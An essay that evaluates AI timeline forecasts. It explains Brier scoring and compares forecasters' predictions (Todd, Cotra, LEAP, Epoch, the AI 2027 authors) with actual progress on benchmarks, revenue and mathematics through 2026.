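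After April 2025 both men moved their forecasts later, partly because events were running behind their scenario and partly because Lifland corrected the model. In April 2026 they moved them earlier again, noting that they had said they would update in both directions. By November their whole team gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. One would expect people who follow the evidence to change direction, but the November change was very large, so either the evidence was extraordinary or the previous forecast had been too confident.

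Mowshowitz suspects the second explanation applies to many of the people who revised their dates that month. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving, so he thinks forecasters should have made much of the change months before METR's report on Anthropic. If so, the revisions were predictable, and the earlier probabilities were too low. He also worries that some people have gone too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50% and considers superintelligence that year possible but not the baseline. In July, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord still thought transformative AI was probably about a decade off.

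A revision is easier to judge when the event and the deadline stay the same. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%, but calls these estimates rather unstable. Readers will be able to check in 2029 which figure was closer.

### Scoring a probability

The usual way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 7% to something that then happens scores 0.93², or 0.86. If she had said 50%, she would have scored 0.25. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 7% scores 0.005, while 50% still scores 0.25.

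The rule rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is *q* and a forecaster says *p*, her expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

She can't affect the last term, and the term before it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Her expected score therefore gets worse if she exaggerates to attract attention or moves towards 50% to be safe.

One bad score doesn't show that a forecaster was wrong, since events with a 7% chance should happen 7% of the time. If she gives 7% to a hundred unrelated events and seven of them happen, she is perfectly calibrated, and her average score is 0.065. But AI forecasts are usually related. When progress speeds up, forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue can all be wrong together, so ten misses may come from a single mistake about the pace of progress.

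Nobody can score a prediction that comes without a probability. It was unclear to Redwood Research what probability Anthropic gave to its forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, because some of the company's statements sounded like a probability above 50% and others didn't. If the AI fails to appear, a 60% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.36 and a 20% forecast would get 0.04, where lower is better. Redwood's own estimate of about 6% would get less than 0.004, or 0.88 if the AI does appear. Redwood expected the prediction to have clearly failed by mid-2027.

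### Whether a wide forecast can be wrong

Critics often complain that nothing can refute a wide distribution. If the middle 80% of a forecast runs from 2027 to after 2050, almost any outcome will seem to fit.

But a wide forecast does worse than a narrow one that turns out to be right. In the forecasts for the Automated Coder that Lifland and colleagues published in August 2026, the middle 80% of Kokotajlo's forecast ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Kokotajlo therefore gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland gave a little over 50%. Kokotajlo's score will be 0.01 if it arrives by then and 0.81 if it doesn't, while Lifland's will be about 0.25 either way.

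The complaint is stronger for forecasts of AGI itself, because AGI will arrive at most once and a single result is weak evidence about calibration. That result will also come too late to use. To find out sooner whether a forecaster's ranges are sensible, we have to check her forecasts of nearer events.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6's result, she considered this much too conservative. The model had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that take people more than eight hours. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

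By November the newest models had reached about 40 hours, which is at the upper edge of her January range but less than half of her March guess. That is 0.7 doublings above her January forecast and 1.3 below her March one. The comparison is rough, because METR had changed its tasks by then and the year isn't quite over. But unless the last weeks bring a large jump, the January forecast will have been closer. She was right that her January median was too low, but she seems to have raised it too far in response to one very uncertain measurement.

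### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

The broadest recent review of such forecasts is Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what he, superforecasters, experts and company leaders had expected. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so some of his forecasts are on record alongside the other panelists'.

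| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was above most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
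| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected FrontierMath to reach 97% in 2030, so AI got close to that level more than three years early. His time-horizon forecast has been much more accurate. By METR's usual ratio, a 50% horizon of 40 hours suggests an 80% horizon of roughly seven to ten hours, and he had forecast about five to nine.

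He gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated how benchmark scores grow. If a certain amount of progress doubles a score from 2% to 4%, the same amount takes a score of 10% to 20%, not to 12%. Neither mistake came from trusting a trend too much, and he would have done better by extending the recent trend instead of averaging it with the old one.

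The review has weaknesses. Todd scored his own forecasts, and he made only five formal ones, which he says were rushed. Three were within his stated ranges, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He had also argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so the overall result favours a view he already held. He does, however, report that his forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high.

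His judgement of company leaders seems generous. He says that what they predicted for six months' time tended to happen within six to 18 months, so the wait could be up to three times as long as predicted. At that ratio, AGI forecast within two years could take six. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website by AI Forecast Ledger, had graded five prominent predictions by September 2026 and marked four as misses. They included Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would by then be writing 90% of code. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its 20% success rate isn't typical of forecasters. But the misses show that people still predict too much as well as too little.

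"Almost everyone" is also a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. The forecasters were mostly junior AI professionals, and half expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were nearly exact on a test of machine-learning research, too high on one programming benchmark (88% forecast, 81% actual) and too low on a cybersecurity one (62% forecast, 82% actual).

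The forecasters did much worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but even tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, would have given only about $19 billion. They also predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. People who follow AI closely may find it easier to predict how the models will improve than how other people will respond to them.

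### The missed forecasts of mathematics

Forecasters were furthest from the truth on mathematics. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the Brier scores were 0.95 and 0.84. The same people had been too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't simply sceptical of new technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

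The surveyed researchers made a larger error. Todd reports that when AI Impacts questioned 1,580 of them in December 2024, their median date for AI solving an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Those are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar reward. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date. Formal validation of the solution could take several years, but by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

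Todd had given this a 7% chance by December 2027, so his score is 0.86. He hadn't expected such fast progress on FrontierMath, and he thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

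A distant deadline can make a forecast look accurate even when it was badly wrong about the timing. Karger and colleagues found in November 2025 that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. That forecast scores a respectable 0.16, which makes LEAP's experts look better at first. But spread evenly over 15 years, 60% is only 4% a year, and a 4% forecast for 2026 would have scored 0.92.

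An error of 28 years on one milestone doesn't mean that the same researchers' AGI dates are 28 years too late. Mathematics is unusually suitable for reinforcement learning because a computer can check a proof, and many jobs have no comparable check. But journalists quote these researchers' AGI dates most, and the researchers made this error on a question much closer to their expertise than the automation of every occupation.

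### How fast *AI 2027* is coming true

The AI Futures Project has graded its scenario more thoroughly than most forecasters grade their predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the actual pace of progress with the scenario's pace for each measurable prediction. Their overall estimate in February 2026 was about 65% of the predicted pace. More data raised it to around 75% in July, and in August the group estimated 70–90%.

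Averaging by category gave a total score of 58–66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. Programming scores were well behind the scenario, at 74.5% instead of 85% on one benchmark in mid-2025. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. Time horizons were on schedule by the curve the team had intended, but a third too slow by the faulty one it had published. Todd notes that by September 2026 the largest AI company was earning about $65 billion a year, far more than the scenario's $38 billion.

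At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 80%, they would run from about June 2027 to September 2028. That is close to Kokotajlo's median when he published the scenario. A story set in the year its authors think most likely should usually place events somewhat earlier than they happen, so a pace below 100% isn't evidence that his forecast was too early.

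But this way of dating AGI also extrapolates, by assuming that reality will keep the same pace relative to the story. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, and adjusting for that moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Then the pace increased. In February they had graded AI's contribution to AI research as behind schedule, but METR estimated in November that it was five months ahead.

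### What near-term scores can show about AGI

The most accurate forecasts were about the economy. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This was fairly easy to predict, since these figures rarely change much in 18 months. The lack of a large effect is also consistent with both early and late dates for AGI, because a system could do very well on benchmarks for some time before employers reorganised their work around it.

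By 2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament were known. On these questions, neither superforecasters nor experts, as individuals, had beaten a formula that extended the current trend. Combining everyone's forecasts made them much more accurate, but there was still no evidence that they beat the formula. Many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, which suits a formula. Even so, critics of extrapolation can't assume that expert judgement does better over two or three years.

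A good short-term record is much weaker evidence that a forecaster is right about AGI. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks, including the risk from AI.

That isn't surprising, because people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI says this is an important part of the disagreement between Lifland and Erdil. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by 2030 and another gives it 5%, but both gave a 70% chance that the time horizon would reach 40 hours in 2026. If it does, both score 0.09, and anyone who trusted them equally before has no reason to start favoring one. To learn who is right about AGI,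 we need questions they disagree on beforehand, such as how soon AI will do well at work that a computer can't check.

AI systems may help with such questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Nobody yet knows how much of that skill carries over to less traditional questions, including conditional forecasts. The date of AGI is far from a traditional question, because AGI has no precedent, forecasts of it are often conditional, and the answer may not be known for decades.

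One question from the 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, superforecasters will score 0.98 and experts 0.83. If he doesn't, both groups will score below 0.01, and the result will hardly distinguish between them.
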